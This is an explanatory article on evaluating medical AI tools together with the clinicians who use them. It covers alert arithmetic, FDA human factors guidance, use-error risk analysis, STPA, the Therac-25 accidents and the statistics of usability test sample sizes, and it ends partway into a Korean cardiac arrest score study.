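# Testing AI in Real Operator Workflows: Methods and Evidence

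## Why a model's accuracy does not settle whether its use is safe

Workflow testing evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) system together with the people who use it, on the screens and under the procedures of their ordinary work. Most of the published evidence comes from medicine. Hospitals use software that estimates which patients will get worse, marks suspicious areas on scans and drafts clinicians' notes, and developers commonly describe such software by its accuracy on a set of test cases. Accuracy matters because advice that is mostly wrong won't help under any procedure. But a correct warning helps a patient only if somebody sees it, believes it and can act on it in time, and a test on stored cases doesn't measure whether that happens.

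### Terms

The operator is the person who uses the AI's output to do a task, such as a nurse on a ward or a driver using satellite navigation. Operators work inside a workflow, the sequence of people, screens, procedures and deadlines through which a task gets done. A pharmacy's workflow, for example, runs from the incoming prescription to the printed label, then to a colleague's check, and finally to the counter, where a customer is waiting.

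Standalone performance is how accurate the model is when testers give it the input directly and score its output, without an operator. Team performance is how well the operator does with the AI, scored on the operator's final decision or action. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, which regulates medical devices, uses the term "human-AI team".) For example, a spell checker's standalone performance is the share of misspellings it underlines in a test file. Team performance is how correct the spelling is in the letter the writer sends. Even with a good checker, that letter can contain misspellings if the writer ignores the underlining or accepts a wrong correction.

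A use error is a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits* gives the example of someone pushing the swab further into the nose than the instructions prescribe. The term does not imply blame. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) calls deliberate or reckless misuse "abnormal use" instead, and defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The FDA issued a new edition under the same title in August 2026 with updated definitions, but the consultancy Research Collective compared the two and judged the underlying process largely unchanged.

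Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a closed road, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to alerts after seeing too many of little value. For example, a household whose smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast soon takes the battery out. Automation bias involves relying on a machine too much and alert fatigue involves relying on it too little, but the same nurse can show both in a single shift.

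### An invented ward alert

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital alert covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The model's sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it flags) is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity (the share of the other patients it correctly leaves unflagged) is 90%, so it wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, and the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is 40/135, or about 30%.

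Seven in ten alerts are false, which a buyer might not expect from reading only "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity". Stable patients on the ward outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a quieter ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same model would raise 99 false alarms and 8 true ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

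Now add the staff. Suppose they see 90% of the true alerts in time, escalate 70% of those (by calling a doctor or an emergency team), and 80% of the escalations lead to effective action. Then

50 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 20.

Of the 40 flagged patients, staff see the alert in time for 36 and escalate care for about 25, and about 20 benefit. So although the model flags 80% of the deteriorating patients, only about 40% of them benefit from its use on the ward.

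Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90%, with everything else fixed, would increase the total to about 23 patients. Raising the escalation rate from 70% to 90% instead would do more good, increasing the total to about 26 without changing the model.

Holding everything else fixed is a large assumption, because the steps are not independent. Developers usually raise sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold, which also produces more false alarms. Suppose sensitivity rises to 90% while specificity falls to 80%. The ward now gets 45 true alerts and 190 false ones, a positive predictive value of 19%. With about four in five alerts false, nurses will probably escalate a smaller share of them. If the escalation rate falls from 70% to 55%, only about 18 patients benefit, fewer than before, even though the model catches more true cases. More patients benefit than before only if the escalation rate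 stays above about 62%.

Trials offer only indirect evidence of how much real staff discount alerts as false ones accumulate. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, covers 14 trials of prediction and decision support. Ten favoured the AI. In the other four, which had neutral or mixed results, the output frequently reached clinicians as an alert that interrupted them and demanded a response. In one of these, the AI found many more possibly missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and later measures of quality did not significantly improve. Because there were only four such trials and the reviewers noticed the pattern afterwards, it is only a reason to suspect the alert format.

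The invented ward is also an optimistic example. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals had installed the model. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

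An attentive nurse would have found some of the 20 patients without the alert, so they are not all a gain. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, 95 of them take almost 16 hours of nursing time that other patients needed. Staff may also watch the 10 unflagged patients less closely because the screen shows nothing, which is a less obvious form of automation bias. Accuracy figures alone therefore cannot establish whether the ward is safer with the alert than without it. That depends on the combination of the model, the number of patients at risk, the staffing, the screen and the rules about who may call whom, so safety is a property of the whole system.

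### Where a working model can fail

The FDA's 2016 guidance describes device use as a loop. The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides what to do, and acts. The device then responds, and the user takes in the response. Harm can arise at any of these steps even when the device works exactly as designed.

The ward alert can fail even when the model's score is correct. If a nurse writes a falling blood pressure on paper and types it in two hours later, the model computes a correct score from old values until then. An alert can also arrive too late to help, after the doctor has already called intensive care. Staff will not notice the score if it sits on a tab that nobody opens or has the same colour as forty routine reminders. The message may also go to the pager of a doctor who went off duty at eight.

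Even if the right nurse sees the alert in time, she still has to interpret it, and a bare "0.7" could be a probability, a rank or a severity grade. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) cites research across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians reported more difficulty interpreting model outputs. Finally, a nurse who reads the alert correctly and believes it may still lack the authority to act on it. She may need a doctor's order to move the patient, and the doctor may be in the operating theatre.

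A test on stored records would detect none of these failures, and studies of installed systems do not reliably distinguish between them. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* covers six clinical evaluations. None reported whether errors came from the model, from the software or hardware around it, or from the user, and only one described its users. A hospital could not tell from these evaluations whether to retrain the model, redesign the screen or retrain the staff.

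When a trained person checks an AI's output before it affects a patient, safety also depends on how often that person catches the AI's mistakes, and this rate has to be measured. *Accountability for large language models in health care* says it is unsafe to assume, as people often do, that the checker will catch them. It cites an experiment in which members of the public using a chatbot named the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Because the participants were lay people, the result is only weak evidence about doctors. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes more relevant studies, in which clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have with no AI.

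### How seldom anyone tests the whole system

Few medical studies of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use real patient data. The most quoted figure is 5%, from a review of 519 studies by Bedi and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, which also found that nearly half of the studies tested the model with exam-style questions. The State of Clinical AI report of January 2026, which Handler summarises, Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) all repeat the 5% figure, so they and the review should be counted as one finding.

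Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that exams are used because they are the most available medical tests and are easy to compile and run. She and her colleagues also object that such tests draw on what physicians know and so leave out nurses and other staff. According to Inside Precision Medicine, Bedi's team repeated an older comparison of exam-based testing to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire. Exam scores are brittle even as measures of a model's standalone performance. In an experiment that Handler reports, researchers changed the questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers", and the accuracy of some leading models fell by more than a third.

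A larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048, or 23%, used real patient data. Only 19 of the 4,609 were prospective randomised trials. The rise from 5% to 23% is not evidence of progress, because the two teams drew different samples and sorted them differently (Chen and colleagues with the help of LLMs). Both percentages also overstate how often models were tested with operators, since a study can use real patient data by running a model on old hospital records with no operator involved.

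Reviews of medical AI have found little research on how people use it in practice. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found workflow or process measures in 13 of 275 publications (4.7%), even though they prioritized papers that mentioned prospective evaluation, deployment or something similar. In *AI enabled decision support systems in epilepsy surgery a scoping review*, 141 of 145 studies computed their scores directly from the model's output, and 130 of the systems were offline prototypes. There is also little research on what changes clinicians' decisions when they have AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* started from 10,027 articles and kept 45, after excluding hundreds that had too few participants or didn't test any such factor. The median study had 86 participants.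 Three of the 45 recruited nurses, who would be the likely recipients of a ward alert.

Most of these models are never used with patients, and it is reasonable to test a prototype alone first, so products already on the market or in use are a better place to look. Saleem and colleagues selected emergency department studies that dealt with implementation, integration or performance. Of the 20 with usable evaluation data, 8 tested the system live or prospectively and 4 asked about users' experience or perceptions. Successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the patient record, design around the workflow and involvement of clinicians than with the model's performance alone.

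Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and 28 of those trials had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as the main endpoint. Three measured an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The true numbers are likely somewhat higher, because the team found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed trials that were not linked there. The FDA also holds safety reports that outsiders cannot read. Still, only an enormous undercount would change the finding that few devices have registered trials measuring patient outcomes. Stanford HAI cites a separate analysis of 1,016 authorisations in which only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from randomised trials.

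Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting prospective trials of AI for medical imaging in 2025, up from 417 the year before. But "prospective" means only that the investigators collected new data, and they may still test the model alone.

### Kinds of evidence

Investigators have eight main ways to study an AI system in use. Each covers a different part of the process from input to action, so a maker or hospital will usually need several.

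| Kind of evidence | What investigators do | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of possible use errors | List the tasks, and what could go wrong in each, before anyone uses the system | Where could a user's mistake cause serious harm? |
| Simulated-use tests | Watch representative users perform the critical tasks without a real patient | Can the intended users do these tasks safely? |
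| Controlled experiments | Give people set cases with and without AI, or with right and wrong advice | Does the AI change decisions, and for the better? |
| Silent trials | Run the model on live data and hide its output from staff | Does the model work here, on this site's data, early enough to matter? |
| Field observation | Watch and interview people at work | How do people actually use the system, or get around it? |
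| Record studies | Analyse the logs and patient records of deployed systems | How often do alerts appear, and what do staff do next? |
| Incident reports | Collect accounts of harm, near misses and recalls | Which failures did nobody foresee? |
| Randomised trials in routine care | Assign patients, staff or wards by chance to work with or without the AI | Does having the system improve outcomes? |

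## Analysing possible use errors before anyone uses the system

A team can look for many of the ward alert's weak points before anyone has built its screen. The team lists what staff will have to do with the alert, works out what could go wrong at each step and decides what to change. Makers of medical devices call this use-related risk analysis. Its results are predictions, so they are weaker evidence than watching people work, but the team gets them early enough to change the design, and later testers can use them to choose which tasks to watch.

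### From tasks to controls

The team first describes the users, the uses and the settings. The ward alert's users would include night nurses, agency staff on their first shift, junior doctors and the technician who installs the software. The FDA advises makers to consider lighting, noise, clutter and distraction, because dim light can make a display hard to read and noise can drown out an alarm.

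The team then breaks the work into tasks. In the FDA's example, the user of a hand-held blood glucose meter has seven tasks: inserting a test strip, lancing a finger, applying the blood, waiting, reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. Most of the work with a ward alert resembles the last three. For each task, the analysts ask what the user must perceive, understand and do. A nurse has to see the score, know that 0.7 means, say, a 70% chance of deterioration within twelve hours, and reach a doctor.

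Next, the analysts list possible use errors, including known errors with similar products, which they can find in incident databases. For each error, they record the harm it could cause and how severe that harm would be. If the harm could be serious, the task counts as a critical task, and representative users will later have to perform it in a simulated-use test.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) shows the table that the FDA recommends for analysing possible use errors. Each row gives the task, the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the control, and how the maker will check that the control works. Makers choose their own severity scale and revise the table as the design changes.

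For example, a nurse may enter a blood pressure reading two hours late, so the model computes its score from old values. The task is to decide whether the patient can wait until the next round, and the use error is relying on that score. The hazardous situation is that the patient is getting worse while the score suggests low risk. The harm is late treatment, which can kill, so the task is critical.

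The FDA ranks controls in the order of preference set by ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Makers should first try to design the hazard out, then add a protective measure, and only then rely on warnings and training. Monitors that send their readings straight to the patient record would remove the two-hour delay. If the ward cannot afford them, the software can withhold the score once a reading is more than an hour old. Telling nurses to check the time stamp comes last because they would have to remember to do it, and the FDA notes that training fades and labels may not be at hand.

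This ranking is awkward to apply to AI, which can be both a risk control and a source of new hazards. The FDA's examples of safer design include automating functions that people tend to get wrong by hand, and its examples of protective measures include alerts. The ward alert is a control meant to prevent staff from overlooking a sick patient, but it also introduces automation bias and alert fatigue. So a maker also has to check, as the FDA recommends, that each control has not introduced a new hazard.

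Six rows for the invented ward alert might look like this, with a severity scale of minor, serious and life-threatening:

| Task | Possible use error | Harm | Severity | Critical? | Control to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Overlooks it among routine reminders | Late treatment | Life-threatening | Yes | Give it its own sound and place on the screen; page a second person if nobody responds |
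| Weigh the score against the patient's condition | Trusts a wrong low score over worrying signs | Late or no treatment | Life-threatening | Yes | Show the latest vital signs beside the score; let staff escalate whatever the score |
| Check on patients without an alert | Reads "no alert" as "safe" and looks in less often | Unnoticed deterioration | Life-threatening | Yes | Set observation times independently of the score |
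| Judge how current the score is | Acts on a stale score | Late treatment | Life-threatening | Yes | Send monitor readings straight to the record |
| Adjust to a model update | Misses the change and reads 0.7 as before | Late treatment or a needless transfer | Life-threatening | Yes | Keep the meaning of each score the same in every version |
| Record the reason for dismissing an alert | Picks the wrong reason | Misleading records | Minor | No | Shorten the menu |

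A thermometer can also be wrong or out of date, but people don't expect it to warn them of problems, so they aren't reassured when it gives no warning. Its behaviour also doesn't change overnight when the maker releases new software.

Model updates are easy to overlook because the screen may stay the same. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a maker that changes the algorithm in its gut lesion detection software but not the interface, users, labelling or training. The maker need only send the FDA a short statement and summary, with no new human factors test data. That is sensible if users treat the new version as they should. But suppose doctors have learned that the old version misses flat lesions, and look for those themselves. If the new version finds flat lesions but misses more small ones, they'll be searching for the wrong thing, even if the new version is better on average. The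 maker should still consider this risk. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the event where the two presented, Fiala confirms that a submission's category determines what the maker sends in, not which human factors work it should do.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks for a broader risk assessment that includes installing the device, maintaining the model's performance over time and interpreting its results. The assessment also covers missing or unclear information, which can leave users unable to tell that a device is performing badly. Some of these errors happen far from the bedside. For example, a hospital and a device maker may both have a data field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients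 report. A technician who connects the two fields makes an error that no nurse could see. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when finalising it was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

### Use error and abnormal use

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, separates use error from abnormal use. According to Research Collective, the FDA's August 2026 definitions draw more directly on the standard. The FDA now defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to control through the user interface.

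Use is abnormal only if it is deliberate and the maker could not reasonably have designed against it. A nurse who clicks on the wrong patient's name makes a use error, because she didn't mean to. A doctor who types in false readings to get his patient an intensive care bed commits abnormal use, since no reasonable screen design would stop him. A harder case is a nurse who mutes the alert for her whole shift because seven in ten alerts are false. She mutes it deliberately, but the maker could reduce the false alarms or make the mute expire after ten minutes, so the muting belongs in the analysis. The FDA's 2016 text likewise counts inappropriate habits among use-related hazards if the maker anticipated them and could have reduced the risk. Makers have an incentive to classify more behaviour as abnormal use, because they then don't have to design against it.

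The FDA's 2016 definition of use error covers only actions that differ from what the manufacturer expected, so it excludes a nurse who trusts a wrong AI score as the manual instructs. An analysis of an AI system has to include such cases too.

### Why severity counts for more than probability

Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts from a single failure or user action and works forward to its consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. A common form of FMEA scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores.

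Suppose a team scores "dismisses the alert for the wrong patient" 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection, which gives a product of 90. "Picks the wrong reason from the menu" gets 3, 8 and 5, a product of 120. The clerical error now ranks above one that could kill someone. But the likelihood score of 2 was a guess, and if the true score is 4, the wrong-patient error's product is 180 and the order reverses.

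The FDA relies on severity to decide which use errors need attention, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many use errors are found only by simulating the use and watching. An engineer can study random part failures by running a thousand identical valves until some break. Use errors differ because one confusing screen may mislead every nurse on the ward in the same way.

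Ranking by severity has drawbacks too. A deterioration alert deals with patients who may die, so nearly every task is rated critical, as five of the six rows above were, and the maker can no longer tell from the list where to start. The ranking also hides small harms that happen often. No single false alarm in the invented ward was severe, but together they took almost 16 hours of nursing time. Once a hospital has real counts of how often each error happens, it should use them.

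### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the best-known warning against guessed probabilities. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died, according to a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner. In a 1986 accident in Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and corrected it within seconds. The screen showed the corrected entry, but the software had not properly reset the machine. Treatment stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator, used to frequent harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

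The Therac-25 relied more on software than earlier models, which had hardware that physically blocked an unsafe beam. The maker's safety analysis, a fault tree, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at about four in a billion but gave no justification for the figure.

A table of use errors could have included the decision to resume treatment after an unexplained stop. Because a wrong decision could kill a patient, the task would have been critical however unlikely the error was, and a designer might have prevented the machine from resuming. That entry is easy to write in hindsight, though, and no list of operator tasks would have revealed the timing fault in the software.

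In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite the Therac-25 as a case in which overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment led people to discount one incident after another. They describe a habit behind many disasters, in which organisations assume that each component has a low probability of failure, multiply these probabilities, and then ignore the result. They argue that accepting a manufacturer's own figure gives a false sense of control.

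### Looking for unsafe control

In the early 2000s Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control in a whole system. She and John Thomas turned this idea into a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe its four steps in *From Silos to Systems*. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the part of the world they can influence. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. Third, they ask when it would be unsafe to give each command, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe case, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken idea of how the system works.

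On the ward, the main command is to escalate care. It is unsafe if nobody escalates for a deteriorating patient, or if a nurse calls the emergency team to a stable patient while someone else needs it. It is also unsafe if the call comes too late, or if staff stand down too soon because the score dropped when an old reading expired. The diagram also extends above the bedside to the vendor, which sets the alert threshold. Unless somebody reports back how the ward responds, the vendor can't know that nurses have stopped believing the alerts. A table of nurses' tasks would probably leave out this feedback, because reporting to the vendor is not a nurse's task.

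STPA can also find accidents in which nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the software silences repeat alerts for four hours after a nurse acknowledges one. The day nurse acknowledges an alert at 18:30, finds the patient stable and goes home at 19:00. The patient deteriorates at 20:00. The software stays silent until 22:30, as its designers intended, and the night nurse has not seen the first alert. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the general case, in which every component in the control loop works properly but the state of the system and its surroundings still leads to a loss.

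### What happened when researchers tried it on machine learning

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian algorithm that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps still applied but needed adapting. For example, the sepsis software nominally advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to use it, the software constrains their decisions and belongs in the diagram as a controller. The same software can therefore pose different hazards in hospitals with different policies.

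They also found missing feedback between the people who collect data and those who build models from it. In the sepsis case, a doctor who does not understand why an alarm went off could order the wrong test. Other hazards came from retraining, updates and wider use that the existing safeguards no longer covered. The researchers regard these hazards as specific to AI, because engineers usually apply STPA to systems whose capabilities stay fixed.

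The study shows that STPA can be done on such systems. The researchers did not compare it with a good task table, so the study does not show that STPA finds more. They also could not check their predictions for the sepsis and insulin systems against later accidents, because both systems were still in development. For the sepsis model, Rismani worked mainly from one published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers.

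Other work points to practical limits. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that all the studies it covered treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. Analysts can then write "the model gives a sick patient a low score" but can't trace the error to anything inside the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using large language models to support it. Rismani and colleagues note that developers have also used FMEA on AI models, mostly to anticipate how a model might behave on unusual or hostile inputs, which leaves out the operator.

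*Unsafe at any AUC* argues more broadly for looking at the whole system. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. Kroll and colleagues accept that good benchmark scores and robustness are necessary, but argue that these are properties of a component and do not establish safety. They cite Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital reasons similarly when it accepts an alert because it worked well elsewhere.

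The paper's argument also applies to risk analysis itself. It warns of organisations that go through the steps of risk management for their own sake, and a maker could easily fill in a table of use errors the same way. The paper's weakness is that it draws its lessons from prominent disasters, so it can't be used to estimate how many organisations with the same rushed schedules and muddled incentives never had an accident.

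### Would another team find the same hazards?

A single reviewer or team probably won't find every possible use error. The FDA says that several experts, working separately or together, are likely to find more potential problems than one. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams in a British hospital carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the same process, the use of two antibiotics, and the teams produced largely different lists of failures. That is only one pair of teams, but research on software usability has found similar disagreement. In 2001, Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed studies in which several evaluators had examined the same system by the same method, and the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Neither the hospital study nor the review concerns AI. Rismani and colleagues' study doesn't measure agreement between independent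 analysts, because one researcher carried out each analysis and the others reviewed it.

A maker can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose each team finds 30 hazards and 15 are on both lists, making 45 different hazards in all. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 60, and both teams missed about 15. The true total is probably higher, because colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

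Even a long list of errors that several teams agree on does not show how often each error will happen. It also includes only the errors that someone on those teams could imagine. The FDA notes that use errors often surprise the analysts, so it considers simulated-use testing necessary however thorough the analysis was.

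## Simulated-use tests with representative users

A manufacturer can find out which of the listed use errors nurses actually make with a ward alert by watching them work with the finished software in a mock ward. If the test comes at the end of development and covers the critical tasks, it is a summative usability study, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. Designers also run smaller "formative" tests earlier, when changes are easier to make.

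The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance gives the details. The August 2026 edition did not fundamentally change what the agency expects of validation testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Research Collective reports that the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the documentation section, and removed an appendix that outlined the manufacturer's report. That outline has in effect moved to a separate May 2026 guidance on what to submit.

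The new definition of a task may matter for AI. In 2016 a task was defined as an action or set of actions, and it is now defined as one or more interactions with the device to achieve a desired result. A nurse who reads a low score and does nothing has interacted with the software without taking action, so the new wording covers her case more clearly.

### Setting up the test

The FDA asks makers to test the final design under realistic conditions, with participants who represent the actual users, and to include every critical task. People count as separate groups if they do different tasks or differ in ways that would affect how they use the device. For the ward alert, the nurses who receive it, the doctors they call and the technicians who install it would probably be three groups. The maker's employees should not take part except in rare cases. For a device sold in the US, participants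 should live there, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries.

The risk analysis determines how realistic the room must be. If the analysts feared that a nurse would miss the alert in the dark among other alarms, the mock ward should have dim light, other alarms and other patients for her to look after. The facilitator does not interfere. In early tests, designers often ask people to say their thoughts aloud, but the FDA does not accept this in validation testing because nobody works that way on a real ward. If a manual would be at hand in practice, there is one on the desk, but nobody tells the nurse to read it. She may phone a help line if real users could, but the person who answers sits in another room and does not guide her through the tasks.

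Participants get the same training that real users would get, or none if most real users would get little or none. The FDA regards a test as invalid if the participants' training differed from this. Some time has to pass between training and the test, because people forget what they learned. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but in other cases the gap should be a day or more. For a ward alert, an hour seems to favor the maker, since a nurse may see her first real alert two weeks after training.

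The maker groups the tasks into scenarios that follow the natural order of the work and defines success for each task in advance. The number of attempts should also match real use. Someone who uses a public defibrillator gets one chance, so the FDA wants one session per participant. If people use a device every day and learn it gradually, participants may try several times, and the testers collect data on each attempt. The test should also include rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm. For the ward alert, one such scenario would be a patient who is grey and breathless but has a low score.

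### Watching, asking and finding the cause

Observers record whether each participant completes each critical task. The FDA does not accept participants' opinions as a substitute, because people can make several errors without noticing them. Completion time is part of the success criteria only where speed matters clinically. For a deterioration alert, for example, the maker might define success as reaching a doctor within five minutes.

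Observers also record close calls, in which a user has difficulty or makes an error but recovers before it would have caused harm. A nurse might open the menu to dismiss an alert, notice that the wrong patient's record is on the screen, and go back. She completes the task, but a more tired nurse might have missed the mistake.

Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that observers can't see. The FDA's example is knowing never to use a certain device in oxygen-rich air. Testers could hardly simulate that situation usefully, so they ask about it instead, with open and neutral questions. For the ward alert, they could ask "What does a score of 0.7 mean?" and "What do you know about a patient who has no alert?" Asking "You would still check on that patient, wouldn't you?" gives away the answer.

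After the scenarios, the testers interview each participant, first about the device in general and then about what happened in each error or difficulty and how. The FDA illustrates the value of these interviews with a hypothetical infusion device. Three participants started to flush the line while it was still connected to the patient, and the observers could not tell why. In the interviews, the three explained that the options on the screen had confused them, and two participants who had made no error mentioned the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigned the screen and tested it again, and nobody repeated the error.

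Two of the FDA's other hypothetical examples more closely resemble a ward alert. In one, a participant ignores a warning that the device is overheating because its earlier warnings were false. Possible remedies include fewer false alarms, a stronger warning in the manual and more training. In the other, a participant tries to pause an alarm but confuses two controls and turns it off permanently. The FDA suggests adding a confirmation step before the device turns an alarm off permanently.

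Some errors don't lead to a redesign. In another example, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe even though they have read the warning, explaining that "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk, because changing the meter or its manual again would probably not help and the benefits outweigh the risk of infection. It also accepts that the test itself causes some errors. For instance, participants may not check an expiry date because they don't expect to be given expired parts in a test.

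Makers could abuse this last explanation, because "she knew there was no real patient" would excuse almost any inattention to an alert. If a maker gives many such explanations, the FDA takes them as a sign that the test conditions were unrealistic, and the maker may have to repeat the test.

If the design causes a serious error, the maker has to change the design, or show that reducing the risk further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Simply promising more training, a clearer manual or a fix in the next version is not enough. The maker then tests the change with users, because a new screen can cause new errors. The second test can be limited to the parts of the work that the change affects.

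### How much 15 users can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, and more for some types of device. This number comes largely from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who observed 60 people with varying computer experience using one piece of software. She then drew samples of several sizes from these 60 people, 100 samples of each size, and checked how many of the known problems each sample had found.

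| Users in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 users found only about two percentage points more problems on average, so 15 seems a sensible sample size. However, the figures come from a single program and count problems regardless of severity, so a manufacturer could find 97% of the problems and still miss one that could kill a patient.

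A simple formula shows which problems a small test is likely to miss. Suppose a share *p* of all users would make a certain error in the test. Each participant then avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* participants avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them makes the error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | With 30 users | With 300 users |
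|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 95% |

So 15 users will almost certainly reveal an error that three in ten people make, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. Most of the problems in the software Faulkner tested must have been common, which is why her results look better than the lower rows of this table. If all the problems had been equally common, her average for five users would imply that each affected about 32% of people, and 15 users would have found 99.7% of them. They found 97%, presumably because some problems were rarer.

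The same arithmetic limits what a maker can conclude from a test with no errors. If 18% of all users would make an error, there is still a 5% chance that none of 15 participants makes it. Zero errors in 15 participants is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 18%, which would be 72 nurses in a hospital with 400.

The formula also assumes that participants are a random sample of the people who will use the device. Volunteers for a usability test may be more experienced or more interested in technology than the average nurse, and so make fewer errors. The FDA doubts that anyone could calculate a statistically correct sample size, because nobody knows before the test how likely each problem is to appear.

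Repeating a task makes a test somewhat more likely to reveal errors that any nurse might occasionally make. If nurses misread one alert in a hundred, 15 nurses who each handle four alerts have a 45% chance of at least one misreading, assuming the errors are independent. They often aren't, since a nurse who has misunderstood the score will probably misread all four alerts.

These limits matter less for the FDA's purpose, since the agency describes validation testing as mainly qualitative. The test aims to find which part of the interface causes trouble, and a single participant may be enough for that. For the same reason, the FDA does not judge a device by numerical acceptance criteria such as a maximum error rate, which fifteen people are too few to estimate anyway.

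### A Korean test of a cardiac arrest score

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) reports results for a system much like the invented ward alert. The system collects vital signs from bedside monitors in intensive care and computes a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest, updated every 30 minutes. A central screen shows each bed's score inside a circle with a border that is white up to 40, yellow from 41 to 70 and red above 70.

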